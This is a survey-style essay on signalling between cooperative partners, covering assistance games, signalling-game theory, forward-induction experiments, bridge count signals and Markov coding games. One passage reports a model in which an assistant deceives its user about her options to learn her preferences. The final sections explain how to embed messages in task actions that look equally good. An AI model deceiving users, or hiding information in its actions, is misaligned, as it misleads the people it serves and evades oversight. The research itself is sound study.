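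Waiting may still have a drawback, because it uses up a spare slot that could make up for a missed turn. If the human starts with bread, either cook can add the last unit on the second turn, but if she waits, both of them have to act. If a cook sometimes misses a turn, the clear choice of waiting could therefore lose a few meals, and the pair would need to weigh those against the misunderstandings it prevents.

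### Imperfect humans

The simulated pairs using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time because the human cooked as if alone. Using three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues then tested what happens when the human makes mistakes or the robot is wrong about how she behaves. The table shows the share of meals that were made correctly.

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects flawless teaching | Robot expects teaching with errors | Robot expects flawless solo cooking | Robot expects solo cooking with errors | Average |
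|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaches, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Cooks as if alone, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Cooks as if alone, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

The human's behaviour affected the team's success far more than the robot's expectations did. Teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if she made errors. When she cooked as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no errors and about 40% if she did. A robot that expected flawless solo cooking did as well with a teaching human as one that expected to be taught. This would make sense if most of her signals worked by ruling out recipes, which a literal observer can also understand. A follow-up with more kinds of human, including some who liked waiting for its own sake, produced much the same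 pattern.

These humans were all simulated, but Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One robot had learned to expect teaching, and the other to expect someone cooking as if alone. Each person did four tasks with each robot, with between two and five possible recipes. With five recipes, teams with the robot that expected teaching were significantly more successful. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes. The overall difference was not significant at the usual level (p = .08). Ten people preferred the robot that expected teaching, and nine found it easier to work with.

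The pilot is weak evidence about how people would behave without instructions. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that didn't, so the labels may have affected both their choices and their ratings. Each person saw each robot only once at each number of recipes, so the result for five recipes rests on 12 meals per robot. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background. Several said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. That suggests some people try to be clear, but the two-turn kitchen task gave them little opportunity to show whether they would give up much to do so.

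### Larger games and hidden information

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game based on the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with a handful of recipes in the 2018 kitchen tasks. A person knows which house she wants, and an assistant has to help without seeing the design. The assistant learns to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then searches through possible moves to choose its own. When it worked with a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Together they also completed slightly more of the design than the simulated human did alone.

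Human players needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the player removed a single block, it inferred the intended height and removed the other excess blocks. Removing that first block was useful in itself, so the player needed no extra action to show the assistant the right height.

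The study offers less evidence about when people should give up some efficiency to make their goals clearer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of human behaviour, based largely on recordings of people building. The assistant learned to make the most of the simulated human's actions, but the simulated human never learned to choose more informative ones. The results show that a helper can infer a great deal in a very large task, but not how much deliberate signalling would add.

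Emmons and colleagues extend assistance games to situations in which neither the user nor the assistant sees everything. In one example, a user chooses between two computers on which to run a job, and her assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers in her own choice have ordinary processors, so choosing the one she likes better reveals only her brand preference. She and the assistant could instead agree that choosing the first computer means she prefers graphics chips. She would sometimes have to accept the brand she likes less to send that message, but she would lose little, and the assistant might make a much better choice for her later.

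If she won't take the costlier action, the assistant may do best by falsely presenting one of the computers as having graphics chips, just to see which she picks. So an assistant that shares her aims can still have a reason to mislead her about her options. This reason disappears if she signals optimally or can simply tell the assistant what she prefers. Finding the best strategies is also far harder in general when the assistant has private information, because the simplification that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found requires that only the human has any.

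In another game, a human chooses one of five products, each with one quality she can see and another that only the assistant may know about. The assistant can't speak, but it can hide products to steer her away from those that are poor in ways she can't see. Hiding a product also takes away information she had. Emmons and colleagues simulated this game and found that when the assistant had no private information, hiding products only reduced the reward. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a limit.

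The partners in these models mostly begin with a joint strategy or a good model of each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers partners who have to develop a joint strategy through repeated play. In each round, the human sees the goal and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward. Even with two goals and four actions for each partner, there are 4² × 4⁴ = 4,096 possible pairs of fixed strategies, and with six goals there are more than a million.

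Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods for the two sides that, over many rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no method fast enough for large problems can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This limit describes the worst case, so partners in a particular kitchen might do much better, but even two partners who want exactly the same thing have no guarantee of finding the best balance between useful actions and informative ones.

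## What signalling theory says when both sides want the same outcome

Two partners who want the same outcome have no reason to deceive each other, but they still need to agree on what an action means. Economists, biologists and philosophers study such problems with *signalling games*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the basic version. One player knows something private, called the state or type, while the other knows only how likely each possibility is. The informed player sends a signal, the other responds, and both receive payoffs that can depend on the state, the signal and the response. In a joint task, the state is the signaller's goal, the signal is her action, and the response is whatever the observer does to help.

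A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In a *separating* equilibrium, each goal leads to a different signal, so the observer learns the goal. In a *pooling* equilibrium, every goal leads to the same signal and he learns nothing. If signals are free, there is always an uninformative equilibrium in which the signaller's choice does not depend on her goal and the observer ignores it. Sobel points out that this holds even when the players' interests are identical.

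### Two goals and two identical bags

The philosopher David Lewis devised the simplest game of this kind, with two equally likely states, two signals and two responses. The two identical bags of bread in the kitchen can serve as the signals. A cook wants soup half the time and a sandwich the other half. She opens the left or the right bag, which makes no difference to either dish, and a helper then prepares for one of the dishes. Both earn 1 if he chooses the right dish and 0 if he doesn't. Their average earnings are:

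| Cook's rule | Helper takes left to mean soup | Helper takes left to mean sandwich | Helper ignores the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for soup, right for sandwich | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right for soup, left for sandwich | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Same bag for both dishes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two perfect conventions are equally good. If two strangers each pick one at random, they match half the time, so they average 1/2, the same as a pair that ignores the bags. They have no motive to lie because they want the same outcome, but they still don't know which convention to use.

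If the strangers cook together again, they can learn from a failure that their conventions don't match. But if both then switch, they will still be mismatched. If each switches with a probability of one half, they have an even chance of matching at the next meal.

A private convention can also be worse than none. If the cook wants soup 90% of the time, a helper who ignores the bags and always prepares for soup is right 90% of the time, while strangers who pick conventions at random are still right only half the time.

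### Conventions that nobody agreed on

A population can settle on a convention without anyone proposing it. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms describes models in which strategies that earn more become more common. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies ends in a perfect convention. Uninformative play is an equilibrium but unstable. A few newcomers who share a convention can do as well against the existing population as its members do, and better against each other.

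This argument fails when one state is much more common than the other. If one state occurs 90% of the time, players who ignore signals already earn 0.9. A newcomer who responds to signals earns 0.5 against players who send them at random, so the convention may never spread. If strategies also change at random, at the same small rate on both sides, uninformative play becomes unstable again when the more common state has a probability below about 0.78. Signalling can also persist when one state is rare if the stakes are high enough, as when the signal warns of a predator.

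With three equally likely states, a population can get stuck with signals that only partly identify the state. The signaller might use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals interchangeably for the third. The observer is then right two thirds of the time, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This happened in 4.7% of runs in the simulations Skyrms reports, although a little random variation appeared to prevent it.

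Signalling also spreads more easily when individuals tend to meet their own type. This tendency, called assortment, ranges from 0, where meetings are random, to 1, where everyone meets only their own type. When the two states have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, signallers can displace one stable uninformative population if assortment exceeds about 0.45. These results all concern populations that interact many times, so they offer little help to two strangers cooking a single meal.

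### When honesty has to cost something

The best-known signalling model, Michael Spence's model of education and hiring, deals with the opposite problem. Everyone understands what a qualification is supposed to mean, but weaker workers want one too. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, use a simple version in which an able worker is worth 2 to a firm and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able one 1. If firms pay 2 to workers with one unit and 1 to those with none, the able worker gains 0.5 by studying and the less able one gains nothing. If education were free, both would get it and firms would learn nothing from it.

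The signal stays honest because education costs more for less able workers, who would otherwise lie about their ability. This cost is also wasteful, since the education need not make anyone more productive. Sobel notes that the able worker would be better off if firms could see her ability directly.

A cook who wants soup has no reason to make her helper think she wants a sandwich. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much a free message can reveal as the sender's and receiver's interests come closer together. Suppose the right amount to spend on a public project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only an adviser knows the amount, and she always wants to spend 10 more. She can't credibly name the exact figure, because she would exaggerate if the decision-maker believed whatever she said.

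If both judge a decision by the square of its distance from their ideal, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". The decision-maker responds by spending 15 or 65. An adviser who knows that the right amount is 30 would like to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If she wanted only 1 more than the right amount, seven messages would be possible. If she wanted exactly the right amount, she could name it and be believed. But the uninformative equilibrium would still exist, and the players would still need to understand the messages the same way.

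John Maynard Smith's Philip Sidney game lies between the two extremes. It is named after the English poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. One animal has water and another may need it. Suppose a thirsty animal has a 20% chance of surviving without water, a healthy one has a 70% chance, and water raises either chance to 100%. Giving up the water lowers the donor's chance from 100% to 80%. The animals are siblings, so each values the other's survival half as much as its own.

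A donor gains 40 points by helping a thirsty sibling and loses 20, so it should give the water. It would gain only 15 by helping a healthy sibling, so it should keep the water. But a healthy sibling gains 30 points from the water and counts the donor's loss as only 10, so it has a reason to pretend to be thirsty. To remove that reason, signalling thirst must take at least 20 points from the sender. If the healthy sibling already had a 95% chance of survival, it would gain only 5 points from the water and have no reason to lie. Signals would then be honest even if the sender lost nothing by signalling, though the siblings' interests would still differ. If each sibling valued the other's survival as highly as its own, they would always agree about who should have the water.

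Even when a signal is honest because sending it harms the sender, both sides might do better without it. Suppose half the siblings are thirsty. Without a signal, the donor does best by always giving. If each counts its own survival plus half the other's, the donor averages 1.30 and the sibling 1.40. With an honest signal that lowers the sender's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the averages fall to 1.275 and 1.20. The donor keeps the water more often, but the harm from signalling outweighs the benefit of keeping it.

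### What cost still does for partners

When partners want the same outcome, a signal may be costly only because the one action that rules out a rival goal is costly. The test for costly signals shows whether that action is worth taking. The cost doesn't have to deter a liar, so it has no minimum.

Extra effort can also suggest that the signaller acted deliberately. A cook might open the right-hand bag by chance, but if she walks around the table to reach it, her helper has more reason to wonder why. She may still have made a mistake.

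Differences in effort may also help partners choose between conventions. Suppose the cook wants soup 70% of the time, the right dish is worth 1 to the pair, and reaching for the farther, right-hand bag takes away 0.1. If she uses the left bag for soup, she makes the longer reach only when she wants a sandwich, so the pair averages 0.97. With the opposite convention, they average 0.93. Strangers who think this through have a reason to expect the first convention. But a pair that already uses the second is in equilibrium too, because a cook who wanted soup and took the nearer bag to save 0.1 would get the wrong dish.

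*Game theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests* makes this point more generally. When interests conflict, standard methods for choosing among equilibria can usually rule out a signal that is more wasteful than honesty requires, because the observer can infer that a less wasteful one would be just as credible. This reasoning does not usually rule out an inefficient convention between partners with common interests.

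Being able to throw away even a very small amount of money can sometimes determine how much partners communicate. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* considers an adviser who can send free messages and also visibly throw money away. As the most she can throw away shrinks towards zero, a strong selection rule leaves only the most informative equilibrium that free messages alone would allow, under a standard technical condition. The partners still have to agree on which message means what.

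### How a sacrifice can reveal an intention

Sometimes partners know each other's goals but still need to know what the other is about to do. In a *stag hunt*, two people choose at the same moment whether to hunt stag together or catch hare alone. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag, 7 for choosing hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting stag alone. Both would prefer to hunt stag together, but choosing stag is better only for someone who thinks the other is at least 7/9 (about 78%) likely to do the same.

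Now suppose that one of them, Ann, can visibly pay a fee of 1 before they choose. The argument goes as follows:

1. If Ann pays and then catches hare, she ends up with 6. She could have had 7 by not paying, so the fee makes sense only if she means to hunt stag.
2. Her partner, Ben, works this out when he sees her pay, so he hunts stag as well. Ann ends up with 8.
3. Since Ann can get 8 by paying, it no longer makes sense for her to keep the fee and catch hare for 7.
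4. If she doesn't pay, Ben should therefore conclude that she means to hunt stag. He joins her, and both get 9.

This reasoning is called *forward induction*. It infers what a person must be planning by assuming that their past choice was sensible. Here the fee has to be below 2. With a fee of 3, even a successful stag hunt would leave Ann with 6, so she would never pay, and Ben would learn nothing from her not paying.

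Eric van Damme published a similar example in 1989. Ben-Porath and Dekel, who developed the idea independently, prove that if one player can make sacrifices in small enough steps, she gets her favourite outcome without making any. This holds in games with finitely many actions, provided that her favourite outcome is unique and the other player's action in it is his only best response. When both players have the same favourite outcome, they both benefit.

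A single fee isn't always enough. Ben-Porath and Dekel give an example in which two partners each choose between two options and earn 90 if they both pick the first, 72 if they both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. A player can guarantee herself an average of 40 by choosing at random in the right proportions. Paying a fee and then picking the second option is therefore clearly a mistake only if the fee is at least 32, which leaves her with at most 40. But a fee of 32 also reduces her best outcome to 58, less than the 72 she could get without paying, so the argument fails. It works if she can choose among many small amounts, but the partners then have to follow a much longer chain of reasoning.

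A more serious objection, from Ben-Porath and Dekel, is that the argument may fail when both partners can pay, even if they want the same outcome. In one of their examples, hunting stag together yields 9 each, hunting hare yields 7 if the other hunts stag and 6 otherwise, and both players can pay 1.5 at the same time. The reasoning then does not rule out that both pay and both hunt hare, since each might have expected the other to hunt stag only if she alone paid. Where partners prefer different outcomes, the last one able to pay has the advantage, because her payment can undo what an earlier payment signalled.

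This problem affects signals about what someone will do next, but not signals about a fact she can't change, such as the goal she was given, since the observer gains nothing by disputing it. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions is "problematic" in reality. They also cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people see some sacrifices, such as burning money, as unrelated to the game.

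In this version of the stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag doesn't reveal a player's plan if making it requires no sacrifice. A player who plans to catch hare gets 7 rather than 6 if the other hunts stag, so she would make the promise too. Sobel describes an argument of this kind by Robert Aumann. But a player who plans to catch hare would gain at most 1 from the false promise, so she wouldn't give up 1.5 to make it believable.

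### Laboratory tests of forward induction

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, tested whether having a message available can help people coordinate even if nobody sends it. Their 250 participants played a stag hunt 40 times in groups of ten, with a new random partner each time. Each player earned 1,000 units if both hunted stag, 800 for hunting hare whatever the other player did, and nothing for hunting stag alone. In most groups, both players could first send a message saying which action they intended to take, at a cost that varied between groups.

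| Cost of a message | How often players sent "stag" | How often they chose stag | How often they chose stag when neither had sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | – | 42% | 42.4% |
| Free | 89.3% | 87% | Too few cases |
| 10 units | 24.4% | 83% | 75.5% |
| 100 units | 11.3% | 76% | 71.8% |
| 300 units | 4.8% | 28% | 22.5% |

Charging ten units for a message, worth less than half a cent, cut the use of messages by almost three quarters but made little difference to how often people hunted stag. When a message cost 300 units, more than the 200 anyone could gain from cooperation, most people chose hare. The results therefore depended on whether sending a message would have been worthwhile, not just on whether people could send one.

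Because both players could pay, the step-by-step argument about Ann and Ben doesn't apply here. Blume and colleagues use a stronger version that starts from an expected pattern of play. If everyone expects silence and hare, a player who pays for a message must be hoping for more than 800, which only stag can provide. Her partner should therefore hunt stag, so the expected pattern doesn't hold. If everyone expects silence and stag, nobody can gain by sending a message.

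The pattern appeared from the first round. In pairs where neither player sent a message, people who could have sent one for 10 or 100 units chose stag about 23 percentage points more often than people who couldn't send any (p = .025). So people probably didn't start by using messages and later learn to do without them. The result doesn't show that they worked through the full argument, because they might just have taken a partner's silence as a sign of confidence.

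The comparison without messages included only three groups. Two moved towards hare, while the third chose stag 85% of the time, so the overall figure of 42% is an average of very different groups. Blume and colleagues also doubt that the result extends beyond pairs. In a separate experiment with groups of nine, people's reluctance to pay for messages did more damage to coordination.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993), one player could take a certain payoff or enter a game in which both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. According to forward induction, giving up the certain payoff should signal that she means to play for her favourite outcome. The option did change how people played, but support for forward induction was limited. Part of the effect came from offering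 the option to just one player, which made her favourite outcome stand out.

How experimenters present the game may also matter. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in which one player could burn money. The results supported forward induction when participants were shown the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they were shown it as a table of complete strategies.

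In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015), forward induction pointed to one outcome, but another was safer and more obvious, and it matched people's behaviour much better. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) studied firms that could invest to keep a competitor out of a market. They found strong evidence that forward induction influenced most participants, yet the established firm tended to keep the market when the theory predicted an advantage for the newcomer. People seem to draw conclusions from what others give up, but a partner can't rely on them to draw the ones the theory predicts.

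### Handing over a decision as a signal

A partner can also reveal something by leaving a decision to someone else. *Delegation as a Signal* (Franaszek, 2025) models a manager and an expert who want exactly the same outcome. The manager has a preference he can't put into words, and the expert knows the facts but can't fully convey them to him. The manager can pay for an imperfect clue about the facts before he decides for himself or delegates to her. She sees that he delegated, but not whether he bought the clue or what it showed.

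Franaszek (2021), an earlier draft of the article, works through an example. A project has a quality x between 0 and 1, and the manager has a standard t on the same scale. If the manager accepts the project, both sides receive x − t, and if the manager rejects it, both receive 0. All values of x and t are equally likely. The manager can give up a payoff of 1/36 to find out whether the quality is above or below one half.

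A manager with an extreme standard doesn't buy the clue, because it is unlikely to change his decision enough to be worth the price. One with a standard between 1/4 and 3/4 does buy it. What he does next depends on how well the clue settles the matter:

| Manager's standard | If quality is below 1/2 | If quality is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 to 5/12 | Delegates | Accepts |
| 5/12 to 7/12 | Rejects | Accepts |
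| 7/12 to 3/4 | Rejects | Delegates |

A manager with a low standard is unsure only when the quality is low, and a manager with a high standard is unsure only when the quality is high. The expert can see the quality, so she can work out which kind of manager has delegated to her. If the quality is below one half, his standard must lie between 1/4 and 5/12, with an average of 1/3, so she accepts if the quality is above 1/3. If the quality is above one half, his average standard is 2/3, so she accepts only if the quality is above 2/3.

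This leads her to accept a project of quality 0.4 but reject one of quality 0.6. Without the information from the delegation, she would do the opposite, because the average standard across all managers is 1/2. For a manager whose standard is exactly 1/3, the final decision is always the one he would have made if he had known the project's quality.

The manager pays 1/36 for the clue mainly to make a better decision, rather than to be understood, and he delegates when it leaves him unsure. His choice is informative because different managers are unsure in different circumstances. In Franaszek's model, some managers would still want to delegate if the expert ignored what this revealed about them.

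The effect is weaker when the clue is less precise. Franaszek shows that the expert still learns something about the manager's standard, but this changes her decisions only if the clue distinguishes sharply enough between projects just below one half and those just above it. At a price of 1/36, a manager with a standard near one half is indifferent between buying the clue and delegating without it. If the clue costs more, he delegates at once, so the expert learns less from delegation about which way a manager leans. If it costs so much that nobody buys it, she learns only that the manager's standard is not extreme, and she goes back to accepting everything above one half.

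The expert also needs to know how managers' standards vary, what managers give up by sending the clue, and how they use it. An expert who has just met the manager may know none of this, and might think he delegated because he is busy.

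## Sending information through choices that suit every goal equally well

An expert can learn from a manager's delegation because managers with different standards have different reasons to delegate. Some choices have no such link to what the observer wants to know. Suppose a cook is making one of eight dishes, and her helper thinks all eight are equally likely. Whichever dish she makes, she has to open one of two identical bags of flour, take one of two identical bowls and light one of two identical burners.

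As with the identical bags of bread, a literal observer learns nothing from these choices. Any combination is just as likely for one dish as for another, so the probability of each dish stays at 1/8. This holds even if he knows that she usually reaches for the left-hand item, because she does so whichever dish she is making.

### What an agreed code can carry

Now suppose the two have agreed on a code beforehand. The cook's choice of bag shows which half of the menu the dish is in, the bowl shows which half of that half, and the burner shows which of the remaining two dishes it is. Together, the three choices identify one dish out of eight without making the meal any worse.

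A *bit* is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. A choice among k equally good options, or a k-way tie, carries up to log2(k) bits. The bits from successive choices add up because the numbers of options multiply. Three two-way ties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so they can carry 3 bits. A three-way tie can carry about 1.58 bits, and five of them give 243 combinations, compared with 32 for five two-way ties. The order of steps in a job can also carry information. A worker fetching four interchangeable but numbered boards can choose among 24 orders, which can carry about 4.6 bits.

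If there are more goals than combinations, some goals have to share one. With N equally likely goals and K combinations, the best code lets the observer guess right K times out of N. A cook with eight dishes and two two-way ties has only four combinations, so each one stands for two dishes and her helper guesses right half the time. When some goals are more common than others, a code can reduce the average number of choices by using fewer for the common goals. If four dishes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the cook can signal the first with one two-way choice, the second with two and each of the others with three. She then needs 1.75 choices on average instead of 2.

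### Count signals in bridge

Bridge players use such codes routinely. Two partnerships compete to win tricks. Each player contributes one card to a trick and must follow the suit led if possible. One player, the declarer, plays both her own cards and her partner's, which lie face up on the table. Her two opponents, the defenders, can't see each other's hands. When a defender holds only cards too low to win, it often doesn't matter which she plays first, so defenders use the order to show how many cards they hold in the suit. In the standard version of this *count signal*, playing a high card and then a lower one shows an even number, and the reverse order shows an odd number. Some partnerships use the opposite code, which works just as well.

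Suppose the dummy has K-Q-J-10-9 of a suit and no high cards elsewhere. One defender holds A-6-3. He wants to play his ace on the declarer's last card in the suit, because she then cannot reach the dummy's winners. The other five cards are the 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2. If his partner has two of them, the declarer has three, and he should play the ace on the third round. If his partner has three, the declarer has two, and he should play it on the second. A partner with 7-2 plays the 7 first and a partner with 7-4-2 plays the 2, so he can tell from his partner's first card when to play the ace.

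The code can be ambiguous even here. If she plays the 4, it could be the higher of 4-2 or the lowest of 8-5-4. He could tell which from her second card, but he may have to decide before he sees it.

The declarer sees the same cards, and she is entitled to know what the signal means because the Laws of Duplicate Bridge require partnerships to disclose their agreements to their opponents. The laws also allow partners to communicate only through their bids and plays, not through other means such as pauses or gestures. A count signal may therefore help the declarer even if it loses no trick by itself, and defenders often signal honestly only when they think their partner needs the information more than the declarer does.

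### Paying with mistakes when free choices run out

A team whose task leaves no free choices can still communicate if it accepts some failures. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) studies a repeated game in which a better-informed player can pass on what she knows, but doing so reduces the payoff. Their earlier paper, *Online Matching Pennies* (2003), describes a version with coin tosses. In each round, a fair coin produces 0 or 1, and two teammates choose 0 or 1 at the same moment. They score only if both match the coin. One teammate, the signaller, knows every toss before play begins. The other, the observer, knows only the past tosses and both teammates' past choices. They can agree on a code in advance but can't talk during the game.

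If the signaller always matches the coin, the observer learns nothing from her play that he won't learn from the coin itself. He has to guess, and the team scores half the time. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes two simple codes that do better. In the first, she uses every other round to announce the next toss. The team is sure to score in the rounds she announces. In the rest, it scores only if her announcement and his choice both happen to match the coin, which has a probability of 1/4. The average is (1 + 1/4) ÷ 2 = 5/8, or 62.5%.

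The second code divides the tosses into blocks of three. The observer always knows which value is more common in the current block, and plays it three times. If one toss is the odd one out, he will get it wrong, so the team can't score in that round whatever the signaller does. Her choice is free, and she uses it to announce the majority in the next block:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
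| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Observer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signaller | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Score | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Her 1 in round 2 means the next block is mostly 1s, and her 0 in round 6 means the block after that is mostly 0s. In a quarter of blocks, all three tosses are the same and she has no free round, so she gives up the third round to send the message. Half the time the message happens to match the coin and the team scores in that round anyway. The average score is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 17/24, or about 71%.

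### Why the limit is about 81%

The best possible score depends on how much information the observer uses and how much the signaller can send. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains that Gossner and colleagues proved that the observer can't use more information than he receives, and that the team can achieve any long-run pattern of play that respects that limit.

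The limit for the coin game follows from measuring uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty of an event with probability p is its binary entropy, h(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain.

1. Before play, n tosses contain n bits of uncertainty. A complete record of the game includes the tosses, so it must contain at least n bits as well.
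2. The observer bases each move on the past, so his moves add no uncertainty to the record. The toss and the signaller's move must therefore supply at least 1 bit per round on average, even to someone who already knows the observer's move.
3. Given that move, a round can end in four ways. The team scores, the signaller alone is wrong, the observer alone is wrong, or both are wrong. If the team scores with probability p, uncertainty is greatest when the three kinds of failure are equally common. It is then h(p) + (1 − p) log2(3).
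4. This quantity has to be at least 1. Above p = 1/4 it falls as p rises, so the highest possible score is the solution of

h(p) + (1 − p) log2(3) = 1

The solution is p ≈ 0.8107, where the first term is 0.70 and the second is 0.30. Varying the score from round to round doesn't help, because the curve bends downwards. Finch, crediting Gossner and colleagues, gives the same equation in natural logarithms and the same solution. The team can get as close to 81% as it likes in a long enough game, but only with much more elaborate codes than the one for blocks of three.

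At the limit, each kind of failure happens in about 6.3% of rounds, and the signaller sends about 0.45 bits per round. About 0.13 of these bits come from rounds that the observer will lose anyway, where she can play either value freely, and the other 0.33 come from rounds in which he is right. She deliberately spoils only about 7% of the rounds in which he is right, which works out to about 5 bits for each spoiled round. A rare mistake is informative because it could have come at many different moments, and the rounds in which she makes no mistake also help the observer work out which message she is sending.

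Sometimes each teammate knows something the other doesn't. In a variant that Finch describes, each toss has four possible results. One player knows in advance whether each result will be odd or even, and the other knows whether it will be low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Each player has four options, so a single move can carry 2 bits. They can use one round in three to tell each other what they know about the next two, and score 69% of the time on average, compared with a maximum possible of about 73%. Without communicating, they can score at most half the time. They achieve this if the first player plays 1 for an odd result and 4 for an even one, and the second plays 1 for a low result and 4 for a high one.

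### The coin game in the laboratory

In *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2013), 180 students played the game in fixed pairs, in two parts of 55 rounds each. Pairs who couldn't talk scored in an average of 26.2 rounds per part, slightly below the 27.5 expected if the signaller always matched the coin and the observer always played the same value. Pairs who could chat online for three minutes before each part averaged 31.9.

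The code for blocks of three would have averaged about 39. *Efficient coordination in the lab* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2019) identifies this code as the best block code for a game of this length. The 2013 paper sets the bound at 45.85, but that is almost exactly 55 × 5/6, the average if every block had three identical tosses. Even the 81% limit would give only 44.6.

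Few pairs found such a code. In one of the two sessions with chat, only 2 of the 30 pairs agreed to use deliberate mistakes to signal what was coming. Other pairs agreed to play the same value throughout, or to switch together when the signaller switched at the start of a long run. Without chat, the highest averages came from pairs in which the signaller made a mistake and the observer seemed to try to read it, but there were only five such pairs in each part. The comparison between chat and no chat is also rough, because the two conditions used different random sequences and simple codes work better on some sequences than on others.

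### Markov coding games

In longer tasks, a signaller may have many nearly tied choices, and the best code is hard to find by hand. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Markov coding game* to study such tasks. A sender learns a randomly drawn message and then carries out an unrelated task step by step. A receiver watches the whole run and guesses the message. Both earn the task's reward, plus a bonus ζ if the guess is right.

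In the smallest example, there are two equally likely messages and three actions, with rewards of 4, 3 and 0, and the pair earns a further ζ if the receiver identifies the message correctly. If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver has to guess and the pair averages 4 + ζ/2. If she takes the best action for one message and the second-best for the other, they average 3.5 + ζ, which is better whenever ζ is above 1. But partners who learn by trial and error can get stuck in an equilibrium where the sender always takes the best action and the receiver ignores it.

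Sokota and colleagues avoid this trap by separating the task from the code:

1. They train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The policy stays varied where variety costs little and settles on one action where a mistake would be expensive. A setting called the temperature controls how much reward it will give up for variety.
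2. At each step, they match messages to actions so that, averaged over all messages, the sender takes each action exactly as often as the policy would. Among the ways of doing this, they look for the one that tells the receiver most. The receiver knows the policy and the matching procedure, so he can work backwards from the actions to the likeliest message.

If the policy chooses evenly between two actions and there are four equally likely messages, two messages go with each action, and the next even choice can show which of those two was sent. An uneven policy carries less information. In the small example, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The first message always goes with the best action. The second also has to go with that action 44% of the time to keep the overall proportions right, so the receiver guesses correctly only 78% of the time. With ζ = 2, the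 pair earns about 5.24, compared with 5 when the sender ignores the message and 5.5 with the simple code.

A well-chosen code can beat the method in a tiny game, but the method still works when there are far too many possible codes to compare. The guarantee is that sending messages doesn't reduce the average reward below that of the varied policy, which may itself earn less than the best one.

In the first experiment, the sender had to cross a 4 by 4 grid from corner to corner within eight moves. The shortest 20 routes take six moves, and at least 296 more take eight moves and earn the same reward, so the choice of route could carry more than 8 bits. With 8 or 32 possible messages, both the method and a standard learning program paired with an ideal receiver did well. With 128, the standard program got slightly more than half the messages through, while the method remained at or near the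 best possible result.

The other experiments used two control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and playing the video game Pong. The messages were black-and-white images of 256 and 484 pixels. Both problems offered two actions, so each decision could carry at most one bit. At suitable temperatures, the receiver recovered the images perfectly while the sender achieved the highest possible task score, averaged over ten runs. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the sender's actions, the pole stayed up but the recovered image contained errors. In Pong, the receiver still recovered the image, but the sender lost points. With 5% of actions replaced, the sender still won about 80% of its games. With half replaced, both the tasks and the messages failed.

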